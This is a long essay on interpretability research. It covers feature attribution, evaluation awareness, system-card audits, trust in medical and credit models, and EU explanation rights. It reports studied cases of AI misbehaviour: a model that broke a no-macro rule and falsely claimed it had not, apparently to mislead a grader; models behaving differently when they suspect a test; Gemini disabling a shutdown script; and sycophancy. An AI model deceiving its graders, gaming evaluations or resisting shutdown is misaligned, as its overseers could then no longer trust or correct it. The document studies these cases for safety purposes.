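Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder are harder to classify. They are in plain English, but many of their specific claims about the text are false. A claim is more reliable if it describes a general theme rather than a detail, or if it recurs across several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure this by comparing the descriptions with the text the model had read. A claim about what the model believes can't be checked this way, so a person may understand the description and still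 be unable to confirm it.

### Working backwards from a bad answer

An auditor who has examples of a fault can look for the features that contributed to it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a method developed at OpenAI that needs only one model, whereas BLOCK-EM compared two. They collect prompts to which the model sometimes responds well and sometimes badly. For each response, they estimate how much less likely it would have been if a given latent had stayed at its average level:

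$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, and $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient $g_t$ measures how the model's loss on the response changes with the activation. If the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit along the latent's direction, and the activation is 1.5 units above average in that direction, then $\delta = 0.3 \times 1.5 = 0.45$. Returning the latent to its average would therefore raise the loss by about 0.45 and make the response less likely. The researchers subtract the same estimate for the good response, average over all the pairs, and rank the latents by the result. The same gradient can be used for all of the roughly two million latents, but the estimate is poor if the gradient changes much between the actual and average activations.

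They tried this on a model that had become broadly misaligned after learning to give inaccurate health information (using 35 pairs of responses) and on a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't (using 148 pairs). In both cases they tested the top 100 latents by steering. More of these latents changed the behaviour than of the 100 whose activations differed most between a faulty model and a sound one. This agrees with the BLOCK-EM result, in which latents that changed the behaviour made better targets than latents that were only correlated with it.

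The same latent ranked first in both cases. Steering with it also had the largest effect, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, and it made the model's responses aggressive and inflammatory. GPT-5 described the texts that activated the latent as long political arguments and emotionally charged commentary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

This latent's index number appears in both lists, so even an auditor who hasn't interpreted the latent can tell that anyone correcting one of the faults should test for the other. The latent's meaning suggests also testing how well the model discusses heated political subjects, because penalising the latent might make the model worse at this, and neither set of examples would reveal that. The method can't discover a fault by itself, because someone has to supply examples of the bad behaviour first.

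### Knowing when the search is complete

Finding one feature that causes a fault doesn't rule out others, as the second set of latents in the BLOCK-EM experiment showed. An auditor could keep searching until they found no more, but the fault might still depend on something the SAE doesn't represent.

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, try to avoid the search by deciding where a concept will go before training starts. They used a tiny network that compresses a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstructs it. They labelled about 83 of its 96,064 training examples as red and added a term to the loss that drew those examples towards a fixed direction $v$:

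$$\Omega = 1 - \hat z\cdot v$$

Here $\hat z$ is the network's compressed version of the colour, scaled to length one. For a red example, the term is 0 when $\hat z$ points along $v$ and 1 when $\hat z$ is at right angles to $v$.

After training, the researchers could suppress red by removing this direction from the activations, without affecting lime, cyan or purple. But when they permanently deleted the weights for red's dimension, the error rose by 0.33 for red and by 0.34 for cyan. Nothing in the training had stopped the network from using the same dimension for cyan. In a second design, they pushed all colours away from the dimension early in training and then drew red back into it. Deleting the weights now raised the error for red by 0.34 and left cyan intact. We would expect an error of about 1/3 if the network replaced red with a random colour, so little or no information about red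 seems to have survived.

A feature can therefore control a concept without being reserved for it. An auditor who tested only red after the first deletion would have approved a correction that also ruined cyan. The second design may solve the problem of completeness, but it was easy to check only because colours are simple. The researchers could test the whole range of hues, and all the information had to pass through five numbers. In a language model, a concept such as deception could pass through many layers, and nobody can list every deceptive sentence. The network they report was also the most selective of the best candidates from 60 training runs.

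Defenders of interpretability can reply, with good evidence, that behavioural tests are incomplete too, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI says this has already affected the results of behavioural alignment tests. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a forum post, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured misalignment rose from 0% to 8% when researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested.

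Models don't always mention that they suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their tool to Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. On ten of them, the tool found signs of this suspicion in more than 5% of conversations, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned it. The tool also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. It is a rough measure, and on one evaluation it detected less suspicion than the model had openly expressed.

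Gaps in the behavioural tests don't make up for relevant features that an auditor has missed, but internal methods can make a behavioural test more informative. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add a certain kind of note to its code more often when it was being evaluated. They then steered the model against awareness of evaluation, which made it behave during tests as it would in ordinary use. They had derived the steering direction from the model as it was before this training, so they didn't need to know what the training had changed.

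This use of internals requires very little interpretation. The researchers need one direction that changes the model's behaviour when they steer along it, and the test still measures behaviour. They must also check that steering hasn't damaged the model, since a damaged model might misbehave more too. Even with such methods, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that awareness of evaluation may be more common than the company believes, and that some faults that appear only in particular contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

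### Internal evidence before a release

Anthropic's April 2026 *system card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how the company tested the model, includes a case in which internal evidence made a fault look worse. The model was told to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts for repeated commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Anyone reading the script could see both the macro and the false statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their tool's descriptions of the model's activations also mentioned a grader and presented the statement as a way to mislead it, though the model wrote nothing about a grader or about misleading one.

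The internal evidence also indicated a likely motive, which matters when choosing a correction. More training on following instructions might be enough if the model had merely been careless, but if it was trying to fool a grader, rewarding it for passing the same grader could make the problem worse. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card, internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment regularly appeared while the model was doing something forbidden, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of them. The assessment found no coherent misaligned goals but concluded that some risk remained.

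Anthropic also used features to decide which conversations to examine. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, describes an automated system that flagged training transcripts in which certain features were unusually active. In one transcript, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. The label may be wrong, for the same reasons that readability scores are unreliable. But a person can judge the transcript directly, so labels used to choose what to read only have to be right often enough to save time.

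In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, internal evidence made one error look less like deliberate deception. Testers had the model solve a simple sum with a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 as if the tool had returned it, which could look like a lie. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only as it wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A separate method that traced the influence of SAE features also showed that the earlier answer outweighed the tool's result.

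The same audit led to a cause that people could confirm without trusting any interpretability tool. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

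## Trust, medical use and the legal right to an explanation

Most people affected by a model's decisions will never audit it. A patient or loan applicant may still trust the model because it has usually been right in similar cases, or because they, or someone they rely on, understand the reasons for its decisions and find them sound. A developer who corrects a model by penalising a feature without interpreting it can show that the model is now right more often, but can't use the feature to explain any of its answers.

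A model's track record is evidence about cases like the ones it has already handled. Knowing why a model makes its predictions can show where that record will no longer be reliable, as it did for the doctors who saw that a pneumonia model counted asthma as lowering a patient's risk. But people can also misunderstand why a model makes its predictions, and a good track record is then safer to trust.

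### The case for relying on a record

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should judge AI models as it judges drugs. Grote (2023) explains the reasoning in *The Allure of Simplicity*, a philosophical study of opaque models in medicine. Medicine and machine learning both produce tools that work before researchers understand why. Because medical knowledge is incomplete, explanations of why something works are often misleading. Evidence-based medicine therefore gives most weight to randomised trials and least to expert opinion. It uses laboratory studies of how a treatment works mainly to help interpret clinical results.

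To test a corrected model in this way, a hospital would randomly assign patients to care with or without it and compare their health afterwards. If patients did better with the model, doctors could use it without knowing what the penalised feature meant. London wants such trials to measure patients' health because a more accurate diagnosis doesn't always lead to a better outcome. None of the corrections described so far has come close to meeting this demanding standard.

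In 2021, Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma proposed a broader version called computational reliabilism. It justifies a doctor's belief in a model on four grounds: checks that the model does what its developers intended, tests of how well it works under changed conditions, its history of successes and failures in use, and expert knowledge. They accept that transparency could be a further safeguard, but don't think it is enough to justify trust.

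Grote finds this account promising but too vague to apply, because it doesn't specify how accurate or robust a medical model has to be. He also objects to its formal definition, which only requires a reliable model to be more likely to be right than an unreliable one. If the old model was right 55% of the time, a new one that was right 56% of the time would qualify as reliable.

Maya Krishnan, whom Casper quotes on interpretability as a means to an end, argued more generally in 2020 that people who ask for an interpretable model usually want something else, such as a justified decision or one that doesn't discriminate, and don't need to interpret the model if they can get it another way. A lender worried about discrimination could, without looking inside its model, compare how often the model rejects men and women with similar finances.

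Grote similarly asks which purposes opacity obstructs, and names two in medicine: making sure that a model works outside its training conditions, and helping doctors and models make good decisions together. He concedes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for the first. Developers could instead train on much larger and more varied data, or remove everything misleading from their data. But medical datasets are often small, privacy rules make them hard to share, and there are usually too many possible confounds to remove them all. Grote cites a study of models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many were highly accurate in testing but relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

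### Testing the drug analogy

A drug trial is useful because its results apply to people who weren't in it. Philosophers dispute how far they apply, but doctors often assume that a drug will work about as well elsewhere if the trial included all the relevant groups of patients. Grote argues that no one can assume this about a model, because its performance can fall sharply even at another hospital in the same city. The second hospital might use different cameras, label its data differently or treat a different population.

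His example is a model that detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists in development. When a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting made many of the photographs ungradable. This is good evidence that laboratory results don't guarantee a useful system. It is weaker evidence of hidden danger, because staff can see that a photograph is ungradable and send the patient to a specialist, whereas a confident wrong answer would be much harder to catch.

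A supporter of London could reply that hospitals should run more trials and keep monitoring the model after they adopt it. This would help, but it is harder to do when developers keep correcting the model. A drug's formula stays the same after its trial, whereas penalising a feature changes the model's weights, so the trial of the old model is only indirect evidence about the new one. Repeating a large trial after every correction would be slow and expensive. In practice, hospitals would have to rely on smaller tests, which may miss the harm a correction does to an unusual group of patients.

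Suppose that a model diagnoses 96% of 950 patients correctly but only 60% of another 50, who have a rare condition. It gets $912 + 30 = 942$ of the 1,000 right, so its overall accuracy is 94.2%. That figure is about right for the 950 but much too high for the 50. Grote points out that drugs have the same problem, because a trial measures the average effect of a treatment and a particular patient may respond differently. So the gap between averages and individuals is a reason not to rely on a record alone, but it applies to drugs as well as models.

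The comparison with drugs is weaker when someone wants to contest a decision. A doctor who doesn't know how a drug works can still explain why a patient should take it, by describing the diagnosis and the alternatives. But a diagnostic model's output is itself one of the reasons for treatment. If a patient asks why her doctor thinks she has cancer, and the doctor answers that the system is right 94% of the time, she has very little to question.

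She can still ask for a second opinion or a biopsy, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's understanding of the model. Grote himself doesn't think that patients need explanations of a model's output tailored to them. He would have them learn how the system works in general from the doctor or a consent form, since interpreting technical summaries would be a burden. The doctor does need to know what the model relied on, in order to decide when to overrule it. Studies have found that faulty algorithmic diagnoses mislead doctors, and that junior doctors tend to defer to the model.

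A biopsy can show whether a diagnosis was right, but nobody finds out whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 665 of them repay, an excellent rate of 95%. If 240 of the 300 people it refused would also have repaid, then 80% of its refusals were mistakes, and none of these appears in its data. Lenders can learn about such mistakes by approving a random sample of the applicants they would normally refuse. Without such an experiment, a good repayment record is evidence only about the people they accepted.

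### Interpretable by design

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people shouldn't use opaque models, such as neural networks, for high-stakes decisions at all, even with tools that explain them afterwards. She recommended models that people can follow from the start, such as a short decision tree or a formula that adds up a few weighted inputs. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, quote her definition of an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or fits what people know about the subject. A lender could, for instance, require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score.

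One of Rudin's reasons is that explanations added afterwards are often unfaithful to the model. Grote describes tests of *saliency maps*, heat maps that highlight the influential parts of an image. Researchers found that maps for a trained network often looked like maps for the same network before training, when its weights were random. A later study found the same with medical images. A doctor could therefore find such a map convincing even if it has little to do with what the model learned.

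Rudin also denies that opaque models are necessarily more accurate. London thinks that the most powerful methods gain accuracy by giving up access to what the machine has learned. Grote and Buchholz argue that once the task and setting are clear, one can often avoid choosing between accuracy and interpretability, because either a single model offers both or the evidence clearly favours one option. Whether the two conflict is therefore partly a factual question for each use. A lender with a few dozen named facts about each applicant may lose little accuracy by choosing a simple model. It is much harder to write a short formula that finds a tumour in an image.

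Grote therefore distinguishes a strong version of interpretability by design, which uses only simple models, from a moderate one, which combines a neural network with parts that people can interpret. He doubts that the strong version is feasible for much of medicine and defends the moderate one. His main example is a network for reading mammograms, which Barnett and colleagues built in 2021 to imitate how radiologists compare a new image with earlier cases. He considers this approach more promising than reliability alone or explanations added afterwards, because it lets doctors check the reasons for a model's output against what they know.

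But doctors may not be able to do this checking well. Many diseases have no known biomarkers, so a doctor may be unable to tell whether a model has found a real sign of disease or a coincidence. Grote also cites research in which people struggled to notice faults even in simple interpretable models, because they had too much information to take in. His defence of interpretable models is conditional, and a hospital would still have to test whether its doctors make better decisions with one.

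Rudin and Grote give little support to the idea that a developer should interpret a network's features before correcting it. A description of an SAE latent is also an explanation added after training, so it is open to Rudin's objection that such explanations may be unfaithful. She would advise a lender with a faulty neural network to replace it.

### What European law requires

Dario Amodei's point that the law requires some decisions to be explainable holds in the European Union, but EU law concerns the decision and doesn't mention the features inside a network. The main right is in Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide this information when they obtain the data. Article 22 covers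 decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this information must include. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient for her to understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The agency provided nothing further, and the enforcement authority decided that the agency had already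 done enough.

CK went to court again, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included the data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check that this information was accurate, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

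The CJEU instead requires an organisation to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, according to the court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over only the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that the Court rejected a detailed description of every step as a sufficient explanation.

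So an organisation can disclose everything about a model and still fail to explain its decision. A complete list of the internal features that were active when a network read someone's application would be even harder for that person to understand than the agency's formula.

The ruling also prevents organisations from automatically withholding information by citing trade secrets. If an organisation believes that the information contains a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see. An authority with access to a neural network could test whether the organisation's explanation matches the network's behaviour.

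The EU's other main law here, the AI Act, regulates AI systems according to their risk. For high-risk systems, Article 13 of the Act requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it, the *deployer*, to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and override it. Neither article requires anyone to know what each internal feature means, and a developer could satisfy much of both with good instructions, test results and warnings about known faults.

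*Article 86*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a person affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

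In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain how Article 86 of the AI Act overlaps with the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The drafters made Article 86 broader than the GDPR rule so that it would also apply when a person makes the final decision but relies on a system's output. Then, in late 2023, the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Wendehorst and Dorffner think this removed much of the need for Article 86, though they still read it as covering somewhat more cases.

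Annex III lists both credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. But National Law Review places AI in medical devices in the Act's other high-risk group, systems built into regulated products. Article 86 doesn't cover that group. If a device misreads a scan, the patient may therefore have no right to an explanation under the AI Act, while someone refused a small loan would have one. The GDPR might not help the patient either if a doctor made the decision without relying heavily on the device.

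### Which duties apply in December 2026

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of them because the technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up their supervisory authorities. The GDPR's duties continue to apply. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but in August Kowalski reported in *AI Act* (2026) that the European Parliament was still considering them.

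| Provision | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Applies |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest certain automated decisions | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Enough transparency for deployers to interpret and use a system's output | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
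| AI Act, Article 14 | Effective human oversight | Postponed to the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Telling people that a deployer is using a high-risk system listed in Annex III on them | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applies from 2 August 2026, but may not be usable yet |

Other parts of the AI Act do apply, including its bans on certain practices and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. It is less clear whether Article 86 does. Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth. However, Article 86's right to an explanation depends on a system being high-risk, and the postponed sections contain the rules that define high-risk systems. An applicant could argue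 that credit scoring is already listed in Annex III, and a lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

Even after that date, the lender might also argue that the Act, including Article 86, doesn't apply to an old scoring model it still uses. The amended Act covers high-risk systems that were already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. If the developer retrained the model to penalise a feature, someone would have to decide whether this was a significant change in design, and the regulation doesn't mention such corrections. A developer might therefore leave a fault in an old model, since repairing it could bring the model under the Act.

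### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model reads payslips and bank statements, adds up each applicant's income and estimates the probability that they would repay. The lender automatically refuses anyone whose estimated probability is below 0.80. One applicant earns €1,450 a month from one job and €950 from another. The model fails to carry a digit when adding these amounts and calculates her income as €1,400 instead of €2,400, and the lender refuses the loan.

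The lender later discovers that its model often makes such mistakes. It finds that latent 20,417 is more active when the total is wrong. No one has interpreted the latent, but penalising it during further training reduces the share of wrong totals on new applications from 4% to 1%. The corrected model gets the applicant's income right but gives her a score of 0.76, so the lender refuses her again, and she asks why.

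The lower error rate might reassure a regulator, but neither that nor the latent would tell her how the lender used her data or what she could dispute. An explanation of the decision has to connect facts about her to the result. The lender can look for such connections by changing her application and running the model again:

| Change to the application | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | Refused |
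| Monthly debt payments of €350 instead of €500 | 0.82 | Approved |
| Monthly income of €2,700 instead of €2,400 | 0.81 | Approved |
| The same €2,400 from one job instead of two | 0.83 | Approved |

The lender could now tell her that an automated score decided the application, and that she needed 0.80 and got 0.76. It could list the income, debts and other data it used, which she could check against her own records. It could also tell her that lower debt payments or a higher income would have changed the result, which is similar to the information the CJEU suggested giving about the effect of different data. The lender can explain all this without interpreting the latent.

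She might reasonably contest the last row of the table, since €2,400 is worth the same whether it comes from one job or two. The lender might believe that people with two jobs are more likely to lose some of their income. But the difference might also be a side effect of the correction, if latent 20,417 responds to applications with several payslips and penalising it made the model score them less favourably. To find out, the lender could give the old model the correct total and make the same change. If the old model gave both versions of the application the same score, the correction would be the likely cause.

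The lender can run this test without interpreting the latent. But a reliable description of the latent, such as "several sources of income", could have suggested the test before the lender used the corrected model. Such a description can help a lender find the right explanation, but it doesn't explain the decision by itself, because the applicant would still need to know how the pattern affected her score.

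Whether the lender's answer would satisfy the GDPR depends on how well it describes what the model did. If the model used a dozen named facts, the lender could vary each of them and many of the combinations. A national court might well accept the result, although the CJEU hasn't ruled on whether tests of this kind are enough to describe the principles behind a neural network's decision. If the model read 300 bank transactions, the lender could remove each one in turn, but there would be 44,850 pairs to try and far more groups of three or more. The refusal might depend on a combination the lender never tested. Its explanation could then be clear and intelligible but wrong, and the lender would not have met its duty to describe the procedure it "actually applied".

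Once people can use it, Article 86 would require much the same answer and an account of the system's role. The lender would have to explain whether a loan officer reviewed the score and how much the score counted in the decision. Until December 2027, the applicant might not know she could ask, because the AI Act's duty to tell people about high-risk systems has been postponed.

The lender could avoid most of these difficulties by changing the design. It could use the neural network only to find the amounts on payslips, add them up with ordinary software, and show the applicant the figures before deciding with a short scoring formula. If a loan required 100 points, and she got 70 for her income and 45 for her payment history but lost 20 for her debts, her total would be 95, and the lender could tell her exactly why she fell short. The network would still contain features that nobody had interpreted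 and might still misread a payslip, but she would see the wrong amount and could correct it herself.

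## What interpretability research should aim for

If developers can correct some errors without understanding a model's features, researchers need other reasons to study those features, and they disagree about them. Some still aim to understand the whole mechanism, mainly so that people can check models whose behaviour may mislead them. Others judge a tool by whether it solves a practical problem, even if it explains little. A third group would stop trying to explain networks from their smallest parts and use other methods instead.

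### Full understanding as a safety check

Amodei makes the best-known case for the first aim in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants something like a brain scan for AI that would have a high chance of revealing a model's tendencies to lie or seek power and its vulnerability to jailbreaks. He bet that this would be possible within five to ten years, and Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

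His main reason is that behaviour is poor evidence about deception. He says that questioning a model to find out whether it is deceptive is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be useful, but nobody should rely on it.

Amodei would leave correction to ordinary training, and he doesn't claim that developers must understand a feature before they correct it. He would use interpretability as a *test set*, the examples kept out of training so that developers can measure the result fairly, so he is wary of training on interpretability tools. He would also limit how often developers consult an interpretability scan during a training run. Suppose a faulty model has a 10% chance of passing the scan, and a developer keeps adjusting the training until a version passes. If 20 versions are all faulty and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes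 is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, even though nobody trained on the scan.

The plan depends on how much of a model the tools can cover. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the researchers had found about 3% at most. He also says that partial progress helps, and some later results support this. Anthropic has used its tools to find signs that models suspected a test without mentioning it, and to find a likely motive for Claude Mythos Preview's false statement about macros. But on the 56 models with hidden behaviours, the best tools didn't use activations. With 2027 a few weeks away, the evidence doesn't show that interpretability can reliably detect most problems.

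### Judging tools by results

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to pursue complete reverse-engineering of models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why they stopped. They found progress disappointing, and most existing methods worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act as agents. They also saw no sign that the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would go away.

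Some researchers who studied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024 regret how they measured progress. They tracked how accurately an SAE with a given sparsity reproduced a model's activations, without knowing how much accuracy they needed or what it would allow them to do. They learned more from practical tests, such as one in which jailbreak detectors did worse when built from a few SAE latents.

Nanda and colleagues now want each project to have a *proxy task*, a test on today's models that tracks progress on a problem they expect in future ones, such as stopping emergent misalignment without changing the training data, as BLOCK-EM's penalty did. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded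 that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They explained and stopped the behaviour without looking at the model's activations. However, other researchers found that some coding models still occasionally resisted.

Nanda and colleagues' main example does use activations. Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against awareness of being tested and measured more misalignment. They used a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features worked no better. Nanda and colleagues note that the direction might itself contain something related to misalignment, in which case steering would have caused the bad behaviour rather than revealed it. They doubt that this happened, but say that researchers have to check.

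A proxy task can also mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could pass its test and still miss every lie the model tells without writing that. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that once researchers have a score to improve, they stop trying to understand the model. Richard Ngo, in a comment on Nanda and colleagues' post, argues that the greatest discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. The team concedes that this may be true and that some researchers should work that way, but thinks too many already do. Their own experience with SAEs offers some support for both sides. The latents made poor detectors, but they led to the unplanned discovery that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing.

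Goodfire also wants practical results, but its plan relies more on interpreting models than Nanda's does. The company was founded to develop and apply interpretability, and it announced a new funding round in February 2026, the same month it published its essay on "intentional design". It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability can improve training.

In the essay, Tom McGrath considers a model that learns from maths solutions written in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training would teach it both the maths and the voice. Intentional design would break the lesson into named parts and let a developer keep only the maths. To find the parts, Goodfire calculates how strongly a piece of text would affect each SAE feature:

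$$a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{i,t}\,(g_t\cdot d_i)$$

Here $z_{i,t}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at that token, and $T$ is the number of tokens. For example, if a "pirate speech" feature has an activation of 2 at the first of two tokens and 0 at the second, and $g_t\cdot d_i$ is 0.3 at the first, its score is $(2\times0.3+0)/2=0.3$.

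McGrath says that simply removing the pirate directions from the gradient will eventually fail, because the model will find another way to learn the voice. He says that other algorithms avoid the problem, but doesn't describe them. Misalignment returned in the BLOCK-EM experiment, which fits his warning. But GRASP's success shows that removing a fixed pattern from the gradient can work at least for a while.

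Goodfire's plan doesn't require complete understanding. McGrath thinks current tools can already shape broad traits such as caution or verbosity. But a person or a supervising language model has to read the features' labels to choose what the model learns, so a wrong label could cause the model to learn the wrong thing. Goodfire's success with hallucinations doesn't test this part of the plan.

### The case against studying mechanisms

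Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, and that studying their smallest parts is the wrong way to understand them. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can keep in mind perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so an explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If a summary that short could capture what the model does, developers could presumably make the model itself far smaller. A summary therefore has to leave out the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where the risks often are.

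This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against expecting a short explanation of a single fault. For example, the cause of Claude Opus 4.6's answers in Russian can be stated in one sentence.

How much the lost edge cases matter depends on where serious faults occur. Nanda and colleagues similarly describe networks as having some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, but they are willing to ignore the tail or just limit its effects. BLOCK-EM's early success suggests that some serious faults depend on structure researchers can find. But the fault it targeted was common, so the experiment provides little evidence about faults that appear once in a million answers.

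Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers used a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performed one task, and the components they found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". That conclusion is harder to defend after the work on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But neither the steering nor the diagnosis of the Russian answers required a full account of the mechanism, so these successes don't contradict Hendrycks and Hiscott's main point.

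They want researchers to study a model's internals, but prefer *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. AxBench offers modest support for it. Steering with the difference between average activations, a simple method of this kind, beat steering with SAE latents, though prompting did far better than either.

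Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had already criticised interpretability research more broadly in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). One of his targets is *enumerative safety*, the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking each for danger. He argues that features aren't dangerous in themselves. A feature that responds to guns might only show that the model can recognise a gun. A model could also be ready to deceive people but have no plan to do so yet, because it has never had the opportunity. There would then be no deceptive thought to find.

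Segerie suspects that researchers can usually do better without interpretability, whatever their goal. If DeepMind announced it had found deception in a model, he would expect prompting to have contributed more to the discovery than interpretability. He admits that he preferred to make his claims too strong rather than qualify each one. The results on models with hidden behaviours mostly support his view, though some of Anthropic's findings about unspoken suspicion would have been hard to get from prompting.

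Potts answers several of these criticisms in a paper he drafted for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic. He responds to the claim that networks are too complex to understand by saying that humans built them and that they are closed, deterministic systems. Biologists aren't discouraged from studying systems they didn't build. But his reply doesn't fully answer the argument about compression, because access to every part of a system doesn't guarantee a short explanation of it.

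Potts has a stronger reply to the objection that interpretability never improves models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of studying an image classifier to find a better classifier. Researchers later examined how language models represent word order, found limits in the original method, and designed replacements that helped models read much longer texts. Potts also uses the second example against the *bitter lesson*, the view that simple methods with more computing power always beat methods that build in human knowledge. The better designs came from analysis, but they still benefited from more computing power. However, he counts informal analysis as interpretability, so his examples don't show that developers need to read individual features.

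Potts finds the criticism about safety the hardest to answer. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used mechanistic analysis to find or correct the fault. Potts wrote that he still had no success story to cite. The diagnosis of Opus 4.6's Russian answers has probably come closest since then.

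### Whether people need to understand AI at all

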